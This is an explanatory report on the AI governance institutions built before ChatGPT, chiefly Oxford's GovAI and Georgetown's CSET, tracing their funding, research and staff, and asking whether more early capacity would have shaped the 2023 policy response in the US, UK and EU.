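# AI governance and policy capacity built before ChatGPT, and whether more of it would have changed the policy response of 2023

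## What was AI governance capacity before ChatGPT, and what does the question about 2023 ask?

AI governance is the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions, inside and outside government, that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Between about 2016 and 2022, a small group of funders and researchers built institutions to study AI governance and advise on it, while most governments paid it little attention. The best known are the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the University of Oxford, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and during 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union took large steps on AI policy. Informed people disagree about whether a bigger effort before 2020 would have changed those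 steps, and the evidence is incomplete.

The definition above follows *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Open Philanthropy, the main early funder of this work, published around the end of 2020. The definition is broad enough to cover both a company's internal rule about when to release a model and an act of Congress.

### Policy capacity and its five parts

Policy capacity means the trained people, knowledge, institutions, relationships with officials and prepared proposals that let a government or its advisers act competently on a subject. A government without it can still act, but it has to borrow ideas from whoever is available or learn while it legislates.

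Governance capacity includes trained people, who take time to produce. According to the *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Lennart Heim joined on a three-month fellowship with little experience, became a research scholar and then a staff researcher, and was a leading figure in the field within two years. Capacity also includes research that exists before an official asks for it. In 2020, for instance, Open Philanthropy funded work by Lohn and by Flournoy and colleagues on how to gain high assurance that an advanced AI system will work as intended, and on how difficult that is. Finally, capacity includes institutions that can keep trained people employed while nobody in power is interested. Open Philanthropy put $55 million into founding one of these, CSET, in 2019.

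Relationships with officials affect whether anyone in government reads the research. During 2023 GovAI wrote memos for British policymakers and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry responsible for AI. Finally, a ready proposal is a measure detailed enough for a government to adopt. GovAI researchers helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on the case for regulating the most capable models and the drawbacks of doing so, and witnesses cited it to both houses of Congress. But the paper came out in 2023, when there was already demand for it.

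Open Philanthropy drew its picture of how these parts combine from nuclear policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, for which Ash Carter and others wrote a report on control of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter and three Senate aides stayed afterwards to draft a bill, and by 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The experts had their report ready during a policy window, a short period when attention, a recognised problem and political will make a policy change possible. But Open Philanthropy notes in a footnote that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them, so even in the funder's own example it is hard to tell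 how much the outside experts changed.

At the start of 2023, governments had little capacity of their own to deal with the most capable AI systems. When Ian Hogarth joined the British government that June to lead its AI taskforce, he found one AI researcher working for the responsible department, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). A year later the team had more than 30. Axios' *Schumer, humbled by AI, crafts crash course for Senate* (2023) reported that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, wanted colleagues to study the technology before they regulated it. Staff at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) described governments and companies that felt pressure to act, had few concrete proposals and struggled to hire experts. GovAI was looking for new donors at the time and had a reason to stress a shortage that it existed to fill, but the British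 head count also suggests that experts were scarce in government.

The European Union was further along. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* traces the law from an expert group's guidelines in 2019 through a white paper in 2020 to a formal proposal in April 2021. Some of the capacity that governments used in 2023 therefore came from their own officials and advisers, so any estimate of what the philanthropic network added has to account for that.

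### The main early funder and its reasons

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion and had funded AI safety since 2015. Many of the early funders and staff in AI governance came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy likewise compares causes by their importance, how little money they already attract and how much additional money would achieve. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, drew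 it to AI in particular. It was concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. On a longtermist view, a catastrophe of that size matters for everyone who might live afterwards as well as for people alive now.

Few others who worked on AI policy shared this focus, and Open Philanthropy thought their reasons were understandable. The issues were speculative, lay beyond most planning horizons, might be impossible to forecast and might not be tractable until later. But Open Philanthropy looks for neglected causes, so the lack of attention was also a reason to fund work on them.

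But it did not know which policies to ask for. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might raise it by favouring AI development in states with lower safety standards. Not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm is called sign uncertainty, which is different from not knowing whether the goal can be reached. Open Philanthropy illustrated its effect with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. The grant's expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. If it also has a 20% chance of producing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units. The cost per unit then doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm.

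So the money went largely to research on which goals were worth pursuing, to training and advice for governments, and to field building, which aims to create researchers, careers and institutions in a subject rather than a particular finding or policy. The funder also backed a few aims it had come to trust, such as better assurance methods, but said it had no concrete list of them. This pattern of spending probably helps explain why GovAI still described concrete policy proposals as scarce in early 2024.

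### The policy response of 2023

The policy response of 2023 consists of these measures, in order of date:

- 24 April: Britain funds a Foundation Model Taskforce, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*.
- 21 July: Seven companies make safety promises, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- 13 September to 6 December: The US Senate holds nine private forums on AI, which Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, documented.
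- 30 October: President Joe Biden issues an executive order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).
- 1–2 November: A summit of 28 countries and the EU issues a joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
- 2 November: Britain turns its taskforce into a permanent body, in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.
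- 9 December: The European Commission welcomes a political agreement on the EU's AI Act, including rules for general-purpose AI models.

These measures differ greatly in legal force. The companies' July promises and the cooperation agreed at the summit were voluntary. The Senate forums were educational. After the second, Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks* that senators had learned a lot, including about what they still did not know. The American executive order instructed federal agencies and, through them, imposed reporting duties on some developers. Only the European agreement led directly to a statute, and that took until the following year. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, Parliament voted on the law in March 2024, the Council endorsed it in May, and it entered into force 20 days after its publication on 12 July.

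### Frontier AI and compute thresholds

Much of this activity concerned frontier AI. The Bletchley Declaration used the term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, and for some narrower systems that could cause similar harm. Which models qualify changes as developers release better ones, so a law cannot just list the models it covers.

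One way round this is a compute threshold, a rule that applies to an AI model once its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes a set amount. The American order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, above which developers had to report to the government, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days.

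The EU set its threshold ten times lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and such a model carries extra duties because it may pose systemic risk. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, exceeded that threshold, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models.

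Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. The paper appeared in May 2024, when the American order was in place and the EU had settled its text, so it defends the approach but cannot have been the source of either rule. Compute is still only a proxy for what a model can do, and fixed thresholds go out of date quickly. Epoch AI projected that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, which could make the threshold hard to operate. Both the American order and the European law let officials change the thresholds.

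### The counterfactual question

A counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without some piece of work. Here the extra work was never done, so the comparison is between the actual 2023 and a 2023 preceded by a larger early effort. The question is whether, and by how much, the agenda, content, speed, legal force or implementation of the 2023 measures would have been different if funders had paid for substantially more AI governance capacity before 2020.

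The cut-off date in that sentence matters. Open Philanthropy's list of grants at least partly for AI governance has 37 entries from 2015 to 2020, 17 of them from 2020 alone. Money spent before then would have had three years or more to produce experienced people and established institutions by the time governments sought them.

The five outcomes can move separately, and a claim about one of them is not evidence about the rest.

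| Outcome | What it covers | An example from 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda | Which problems governments took up | Britain's taskforce began with adoption and competitiveness as well as safety; the institute that replaced it tested models for danger |
| Content | What a measure asked for | A threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in the United States |
| Speed | How soon governments acted | The American order came eleven months after ChatGPT |
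| Legal force | Whether a measure bound anyone | Voluntary promises in July, an agreement on binding law in December |
| Implementation | Whether agencies could carry the measure out | The American order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose reporting duties |

This question is about the effect of adding capacity, which is different from whether the existing capacity mattered. To judge the latter, one would imagine 2023 without GovAI and CSET, and the staff whom GovAI lent to the British government would be relevant evidence. They are much weaker evidence about what more capacity would have done. A second GovAI might have achieved little if ministries already had as many outside advisers as they could use, or more than the first if the network was too thin to work in several capitals at once. In early 2024 GovAI was still hoping to hire one or two policy researchers in Washington,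 which suggests the network may have been that thin.

Whether the influence was good is a separate question. A critic who thinks compute thresholds were a mistake could agree that more capacity would have made them stricter and more widespread, and consider that a harm. Open Philanthropy wrote that even the AI governance work it thought had improved the odds of a good outcome had presumably done so by a very small amount in each case, and that there was typically still some uncertainty about whether the work had helped or harmed.

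## What did Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI build before 2023?

Before 2023 GovAI was a small academic group that wrote mainly about international security, public opinion and the long-run effects of AI on power and wealth. It published little on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. But several people who spent time there later worked on AI policy in companies and think tanks, and its founder had argued in 2020 that such people would matter more than the papers.

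### From Yale to Oxford to independence

GovAI's documents date its beginning to both 2016 and 2018. Its website lists two forerunners, the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which started at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, which started at Oxford in 2017. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded the centre under its present name in 2018 as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that it was founded ten years earlier, which is correct only if one counts from the Yale group.

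The 2018 founding mostly renamed an existing group. Dafoe was still an assistant professor at Yale when he began helping to build an "AI Politics and Policy Group" at Oxford. He finished the first draft of the centre's research agenda in July 2017, and in the version published in August 2018 he still described most of the people who had helped him as members of the Governance of AI Program.

GovAI left Oxford in June 2021, according to the *Centre for the Governance of AI* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It became a non-profit but not yet a separate legal entity, and in 2024 it was still preparing to leave its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, a charity that provided its legal home. Anne le Roux, one of the founding team in 2021, had helped to assess what an independent GovAI should work on. GovAI called 2021 a transitional year and planned to spend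 2022 enlarging the team and sorting out its management.

By 2020 a few people had worked on AI governance for up to four years, but under the centre's name for less than two. The independent organisation that governments dealt with in 2023 was about two years old.

### Staff, fellows and money

GovAI had seven core researchers in 2019 and a wider network of 16 affiliates and collaborators, some of whom had jobs elsewhere. A year later it had nine researchers and 21 affiliates. The table adds figures from later annual reports, including GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Fellows are people new to the field who spend about three months on a research project.

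| Year | Researchers and staff | Fellows | Fellowship applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 7 core researchers | 5 | Over 250 |
| 2020 | 9 core researchers | – | – |
| 2022 | – | 12 | – |
| 2023 | – | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 25 people in May, including operations | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | Research team grew from 11 to 17 | 74 | – |

The first fellowship, in 2019, had at least 50 applicants for every place. That suggests a lack of interest did not keep the programme small, although application counts are poor evidence of how many applicants could have done the work. Interest also went up and down. GovAI reported that applications had grown more than a hundredfold in the three years to 2024, which implies fewer than 100 applications around 2021.

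Open Philanthropy had given the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum page. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had added more than $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000, bringing the total to roughly $3.8 million. In 2023 alone, GovAI spent $3.9 million, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors, $1.1 million on overheads and $200,000 on travel and venues.

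The earlier total probably understates what the first years cost, because GovAI was part of a university institute with its own resources, and in 2019 GovAI also thanked the Future of Life Institute and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative for funding. But little of the recorded funding seems to have come early. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000, through another charity, to bring over two senior researchers and a postdoc. Good Ventures records further support in December 2021. If those two grants make up Open Philanthropy's total to July 2022, about $2.5 million of it arrived in the year before ChatGPT's release, too late to train anyone who would be experienced by 2023.

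Later grants were much larger. The next one after December 2021 was for $3 million. Open Philanthropy lists another of almost $3 million in February 2025, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records $2.8 million more four months later. Each was about as large as the same funder's total giving to GovAI by mid-2022.

### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, divided the field into three parts and compared them to the problems of building a city. He likened the "technical landscape" to the price and strength of steel, "AI politics" to the competing aims of developers, residents and businesses, and "AI ideal governance" to the master plan.

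On the technical side, Dafoe asked whether AI would improve suddenly across many tasks or gradually and unevenly, and whether new capabilities would favour attack or defence. He also asked how much it would cost to make an advanced system safe. On the optimistic view he described, spending 1–10% of the system's development cost on safety would prevent a catastrophe. A middle view put the figure at 10–100%, and on the most pessimistic view safety would cost more than the system itself. The answer matters for governance because existing institutions might cope if safety is cheap, but competing developers will be more tempted to skimp on it if it is expensive.

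The questions on politics included whether AI surveillance and persuasion would make authoritarian governments more durable, when a state might take control of AI research, and whether a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead. Dafoe also sketched four kinds of international body that might prevent a race. The weakest would set safety standards, and he thought it almost certainly feasible. The next would check compliance and authorise sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does. The third would be able to enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

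On ideal governance, Dafoe asked which values different groups could agree on, and which institutions could keep the world safe without leading to totalitarianism or a tyranny of the majority. He called this the least developed part of both the document and the AI governance field.

The agenda left out most of what an official drafting a rule in 2023 would have needed. Dafoe focused on extreme risks because his intended readers gave them priority, though he did not claim that they were likely or the most important. He also deliberately gave no strong advice on what to study first. The one heading that mentions regulation pairs it with public opinion, and no section covers how an agency should license, test or inspect AI developers. Computing power appears mostly as something to measure when forecasting progress. Dafoe briefly asked how a government might close off access to it, and GovAI's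 researchers studied that question in detail several years later.

He soon noticed part of the gap. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), a set of conference slides, added a fourth part called "Policy", for turning long-term goals into concrete near-term action. His example was the windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share profits above some threshold, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. The proposal was worked out, but it addressed a situation that no government faced in 2023.

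### What the early research was about

In 2019, GovAI produced one major report, nine academic publications, four opinion articles and a doctoral thesis. Neither the report nor any of the academic publications was mainly about large language models. The closest item on GovAI's list is an OpenAI blog post introducing the language model GPT-2. GovAI listed it because Miles Brundage, who co-wrote it, was a GovAI affiliate as well as an OpenAI employee.

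Some of the centre's other work was close to the questions governments faced in 2023. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. In computer security, disclosing a flaw often helps defenders because someone can fix it, but they argued that one cannot assume the same for AI. Governments faced a version of this problem in 2023 when they considered whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to download. Peter Cihon wrote on international technical standards for AI and led a joint submission on the subject to the US government. Garfinkel worked on how to interpret the growth in computing power used for AI.

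Other topics mattered less to the response of 2023, including the windfall clause, legal tools for keeping agreements alive through a period of upheaval, and the effects of AI that learns from less data. A study by Garfinkel and Dafoe used simple models of invasions and cyberattacks to show that extra investment on both sides can favour the attacker at first and the defender later, but this result is hard to connect to any of the 2023 measures. A 2020 paper on cooperative AI, which is about getting AI systems and people to work together, had a clearer effect, though on research funding rather than government policy. GovAI credits it with the creation of a $15 million foundation.

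Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans, and Zhang reported that an overwhelming majority wanted careful management of AI but disagreed about how to regulate particular uses. This finding could reassure a politician that acting on AI would be popular, but it would be little help in deciding what to do.

In 2024, Garfinkel wrote that GovAI had bet on AI, and especially general-purpose AI, nearly a decade earlier. This is fair as a description of the ideas, since the 2018 agenda discusses at length what might follow if a machine could reason across many domains. But these machines were hypothetical, and research on actual general-purpose models came mostly later. Between January 2023 and March 2024, GovAI researchers wrote or contributed to more than 60 pieces, including studies of tests for dangerous capabilities, the open release of models, and rules requiring cloud companies to identify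 customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Much of the work that officials could use directly therefore appeared while they were already making decisions.

Dafoe wanted a broad field partly because he did not think anyone could predict which kind of AI would matter, and it would be harsh to blame the early researchers for not doing so. His later essay *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) describes three ways of picturing advanced AI: as one or a few superintelligent agents, as a large population of diverse systems, or as a general-purpose technology like electricity. The first picture directs attention to the few groups likely to build such an agent. In the other two, the danger could come through nuclear strategy, labour markets or competition policy, so the field needs people who understand those subjects.

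### Dafoe's account of how research has effects

In the same essay, Dafoe explained what all this research was for. He reasoned that someone, such as a chief executive, a general or a head of state, would eventually make an important decision about AI, and that research helps by producing "assets" that improve the decision. These assets include written answers to questions, competent advisers, the trust and connections that get those advisers a hearing, and a shared understanding of the risks.

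Dafoe contrasted two views of where the value of AI governance research lies. On the "product model", a funder pays for research to get the written answer, as with research on a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows what the product should do. On the "field-building model", most of the value comes from training people, bringing in experts from other subjects, giving thoughtful people some authority and helping junior researchers find jobs. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value came from things other than the written product, though he still thought researchers should try to write good papers. Governments fund basic science in a similar way. They award grants on the merits of the research but justify the programme by the trained people and new businesses it creates.

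Dafoe's main evidence was the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But the attempt at international control in 1945–46 depended on details that nobody could have planned for, including Soviet espionage, commercial interest in nuclear energy and the personalities of the negotiators. He concluded that a blueprint written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, while people who have practised thinking about the problem can adapt, though they also need access to whoever is making the decision.

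The 80% is one person's estimate, and he ran a centre that depended on grants, so he had a reason to favour an account in which its value went beyond its papers. The theory is also hard to test, because a centre can nearly always point to a network or a more experienced researcher as evidence of its value. Written proposals can matter too, as the report on Soviet weapons probably did in 1991, although Ash Carter's team wrote it for a crisis that had already begun.

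The authorship of later work gives some support to Dafoe's view. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that witnesses cited to Congress, had 24 authors, at least seven of whom had worked with or visited GovAI by 2020. They include Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, who had both worked on the windfall clause, and Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager, the two visiting senior researchers of 2020. Their earlier topics had little to do with licensing AI developers, but they were available when the subject came up. Some of them might well have written about it even without GovAI.

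### Where the people went

If most of the value was in people, it matters where they were working when governments began to look for help. Records from GovAI and Dafoe make it possible to follow six of them.

Two people at GovAI already had second jobs in 2019. Brundage was at OpenAI, and Remco Zwetsloot, a doctoral scholar at GovAI, was at CSET in Washington, where he co-wrote reports on the American AI workforce. Dafoe left for Google DeepMind, and by July 2024 he was its director of frontier safety and governance and still a trustee of GovAI. Le Roux joined Anthropic in early 2023 as chief of staff to its president. By May 2024, Lennart Heim had left to lead work on technical governance at RAND, an American research organisation that advises government, and Emma Bluemke, who had managed GovAI's research and fellowships, had joined Anthropic.

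Four of the six went to AI companies, two to think tanks and none directly to a government. These six were prominent enough to be named in the records, so they are not a reliable guide to where people generally went. Some former fellows did take government jobs, including at Britain's AI Safety Institute, while others went to RAND, the AI Now Institute, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Among the first research scholars, who had one-year posts, one went on to lead a team at the British think tank Demos and another founded an organisation for dialogue between American and Chinese researchers. GovAI did not publish totals by type of employer, so the share that went to companies is unknown.

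Dafoe explained his own move to DeepMind in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He had been informally advising two of the company's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and thought he could do more from inside, where he would understand its decisions better and could advise more of the people making them. This fits his 2020 essay, which includes company executives among the people whose decisions matter. Improving a developer's safety policy may also leave less work for a regulator.

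But these moves were at least partly a loss for public policy capacity. A ministry cannot assign work to an Anthropic employee, and it has reason to be wary of a company's advice on its own regulation. The departures also affected GovAI's ability to train replacements. Bluemke had turned the fellowship from a loosely organised cohort of four into a large programme, and GovAI had to hire someone else to run it while preparing for its biggest intake so far.

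## What did Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology do with its 2019 grant?

CSET used the grant to build a staff of more than 50 in under three years. Its staff wrote mainly about what AI meant for American security and competition with China, and much less about how the United States should regulate general-purpose models at home. CSET was closer to government than GovAI. Several of its senior people took White House jobs in 2021, and its first director went on to run RAND.

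### The case for $55 million

Open Philanthropy recommended the five-year grant in January 2019, and Muehlhauser (2019) announced it on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. The grant came to about $11 million a year. That yearly amount was nearly three times the total GovAI had received from its main recorded donors by July 2022.

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in the public record of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected demands for government action to become more frequent as AI improved. It thought large spending decisions or regulations could greatly change the technology's benefits and risks, but that the effect would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019. So it paid for a source of good advice and did not ask for any particular policy.

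Open Philanthropy also relied on an argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. Danzig thought that national security officials paid too much attention to staying technologically ahead of rivals. Superiority does not prevent accidents or "emergent effects", which come from a whole system rather than any one part. His example was the First World War, which he saw as an effect of the way states had adapted to new technology. Open Philanthropy thought that some of the worst risks from advanced AI were of these two kinds, including arms races and first strikes by states afraid of losing their weapons, and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these risks much worse.

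The funder made the grant in large part because of Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. He had run IARPA, the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. The funder had privately asked defence and intelligence leaders about his reputation. It also thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

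His founding team included William Hannas, formerly the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science; Michael Sulmeyer, who had directed cyber policy planning at the Pentagon; and Dewey Murdick, who had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy itself.

CSET had three main goals. It would assess technological developments around the world, especially in countries that concerned American policymakers. It would also write reports and give briefings with practical options for officials, and prepare staff, students and affiliates for important policy jobs.

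### How the funding passed $100 million

Open Philanthropy added to the grant twice in 2021. It recommended another $8 million in January, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38.92 million over three years. Open Philanthropy also gave $3.33 million for a study of dual-use biology, research that could help make weapons as well as medicines. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million in November 2019 for CyberAI, a CSET programme on AI and cybersecurity, and the foundation added $3 million in March 2022.

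| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million | Launch |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2 million | CyberAI |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38.92 million | General support |
| After the August 2021 grant | Open Philanthropy | $3.33 million | Dual-use biology |
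| March 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | $3 million | CyberAI |

In August 2021, CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, bringing total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The $42 million is probably the August grant plus the biology grant, which total $42.25 million. Adding the original $55 million and Hewlett's first $2 million gives $99.25 million, so CSET's total almost certainly includes the $8 million Open Philanthropy gave in January. Open Philanthropy's four grants add up to $105.25 million.

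The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives a lower figure of $97 million for Open Philanthropy's support between 2019 and 2021. This matches the sum without the January grant, so it is probably about $8 million too low. On either figure, CSET depended overwhelmingly on Open Philanthropy, which provided about 95% of the money in the table.

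### Data, translation and briefings

CSET employed data scientists, software engineers, survey specialists and translators as well as policy analysts. The data team collected and classified large sets of documents, and the analysts used them to answer questions officials had been debating with little evidence. CSET's *Who We Are* reports nearly 60 datasets ready for this kind of work.

In the 2022 report *Banned in D.C.*, for example, Jack Corrigan and two co-authors searched public purchasing records for equipment and services from five Chinese companies that the federal government had banned. They found that at least 1,681 state and local bodies in 49 states had bought from these companies between 2015 and 2021. Corrigan thought it was probably impossible to replace everything, and recommended spending the available money where the security risk was greatest. An official could use this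 finding without knowing how AI works. One co-author, Michael Kratsios, had been US chief technology officer under President Trump.

The translators worked mostly on Chinese documents, including China's fourteenth five-year plan and its industrial strategy, "Made in China 2025". They also translated Russia's national AI strategy. According to CSET (2023), they had completed 510 documents by the end of 2023, 192 of which were public. People outside CSET could also request translations, so the service gave the wider security community some capacity that it would otherwise have had to buy or do without.

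CSET delivered its findings in reports, briefings, congressional testimony and a newsletter. Murdick, who succeeded Matheny as director, wrote in *Nature* in 2022 that experts who get to speak to policymakers are tempted to present their latest results when they should explain why policymakers ought to care. In 2023 CSET tried blog posts and one-page versions of reports to answer officials faster.

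CSET started in 2019 with two people. By August 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. By the end of 2023 it had 63 full-time staff and had published more than 250 reports, over 50 of them that year. It also gave more than 300 briefings and testified eight times in 2023. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports over 80 pieces of analysis for 2024.

These numbers come from CSET itself and measure its activity. Citations are slightly better evidence that its work was used. By 2021 the White House, the National Security Commission on AI, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service had cited CSET's work. But Matheny was a member of the commission, and officials often cite research to support decisions they have already made.

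### Why security and China came first

Matheny chose AI as CSET's subject for its first two years partly because he saw a shortage of analysis. He said in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny* that policymakers had become increasingly interested in AI over the previous four years, and that demand for analysis had grown much faster than supply. Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019) listed the first topics as scientific and industrial competitiveness, the movement of talent and knowledge, and the interaction of AI with other technologies.

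These topics suited Washington in 2019. The federal government already issued visas, licensed exports and bought military equipment, so officials had the legal powers to act on a report about any of these subjects. No agency had comparable powers over companies that trained general-purpose models, and few officials had any reason to want them. American thinking was also moving in CSET's direction before CSET existed. Emily Weinstein, a CSET researcher, told Bloomberg in 2022 that officials had begun to rethink export controls under President Obama and that the change had sped up under Trump. Both parties were concerned about China, which helped a centre that wanted to be nonpartisan.

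Murdick wrote in *Nature* that the weaknesses in the computer chip supply chain had been known for decades, but the government acted only after it came to see them as a matter of national and economic security. He gave a few CSET analysts some of the credit for that change of view and for the resulting CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funded the American chip industry. CSET's research also informed officials who were considering how to limit China's access to chip technology.

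Because of its choice of subject, CSET did less work on domestic regulation. Only one of its five lines of research in 2023, the assessment of AI systems, dealt mainly with standards, testing, auditing and regulation. The other four covered the use of AI by the United States and its allies, national competitiveness, the workforce, and the methods that China and other countries use to acquire technology.

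CSET's work with Congress in 2023 followed a similar pattern. Its highlights for the year include six hearings before Congress or the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Three were about China's education system, North Korea's illicit computer workers and the theft of intellectual property. At the other three, Murdick and Anna Puglisi discussed recent advances in AI and the threats from advanced technology. Huey-Meei Chang briefed senators on Chinese AI research at one of the Senate's private AI forums that December.

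CSET studied large language models before ChatGPT. In May 2021 it published research on how they could automate disinformation, and that October it held a workshop on the subject with OpenAI and Stanford. Its researchers briefed the White House science office on the results in March 2023. This gave officials a head start on one misuse of the technology, but it fell far short of a plan for what to require of every developer of a powerful model.

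CSET, like GovAI, did more of its governance work after governments had started asking for it. It held a workshop with Google DeepMind on the risks of frontier AI in July 2023, the same month seven companies made their promises to the White House. In 2024 CSET published research on how American agencies could use their existing legal powers to address AI safety. That December it opened AGORA, a public database of AI laws and standards, more than a year after President Biden's executive order.

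CSET also disagreed with some of its allies about what to regulate. It argued before ChatGPT that the growth in the computing power used for AI was slowing, and its survey of more than 400 AI researchers suggested that skilled people mattered more. Murdick later wrote that CSET had brought evidence to a discussion of compute that could "drift toward groupthink". The predicted slowdown now looks wrong, since developers went on to train much larger models. Still, the disagreement suggests that a bigger CSET might have produced more doubts about compute thresholds as easily as more support for them.

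### Where its people went

Matheny left CSET for the White House in March 2021. He was deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, and he also held posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He left the White House in June 2022 and became president and chief executive of RAND the next month. RAND worked on American AI policy in 2023, and Matheny still ran it in April 2026.

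Ben Buchanan joined CSET as a faculty fellow in 2019, while he was teaching at Georgetown, and was the principal investigator of its CyberAI project, which began in January 2020. Matheny then brought him into the White House to help with AI policy, and he later became its special adviser on AI. According to documents the Washington Examiner obtained, his first appointment was under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and other organisations, and Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits while the government reimbursed it each month. Critics later objected to such arrangements because of CSET's funding. Buchanan said he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

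Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow at CSET, became senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council in January 2021. Saif Khan, a research fellow who had studied the chip supply chain, worked on technology at the council during the Biden administration and then advised the secretary of commerce. In 2022 Remco Zwetsloot, also from CSET, helped found the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in government.

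Toner stayed at CSET, where she directed strategy and later also a programme of grants for technical research on questions such as how to make sure that general-purpose systems work as intended. Before CSET opened, she had lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as a GovAI research affiliate. She was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. In September 2025 she became CSET's interim executive director.

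Four of these six people went into the federal government, while none of the six from GovAI went directly into a government. We can't infer much about the average employee from such small groups, but the contrast fits the centres' different purposes. CSET reported in 2021 that former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office, Congress and other parts of government, but gave no names or totals.

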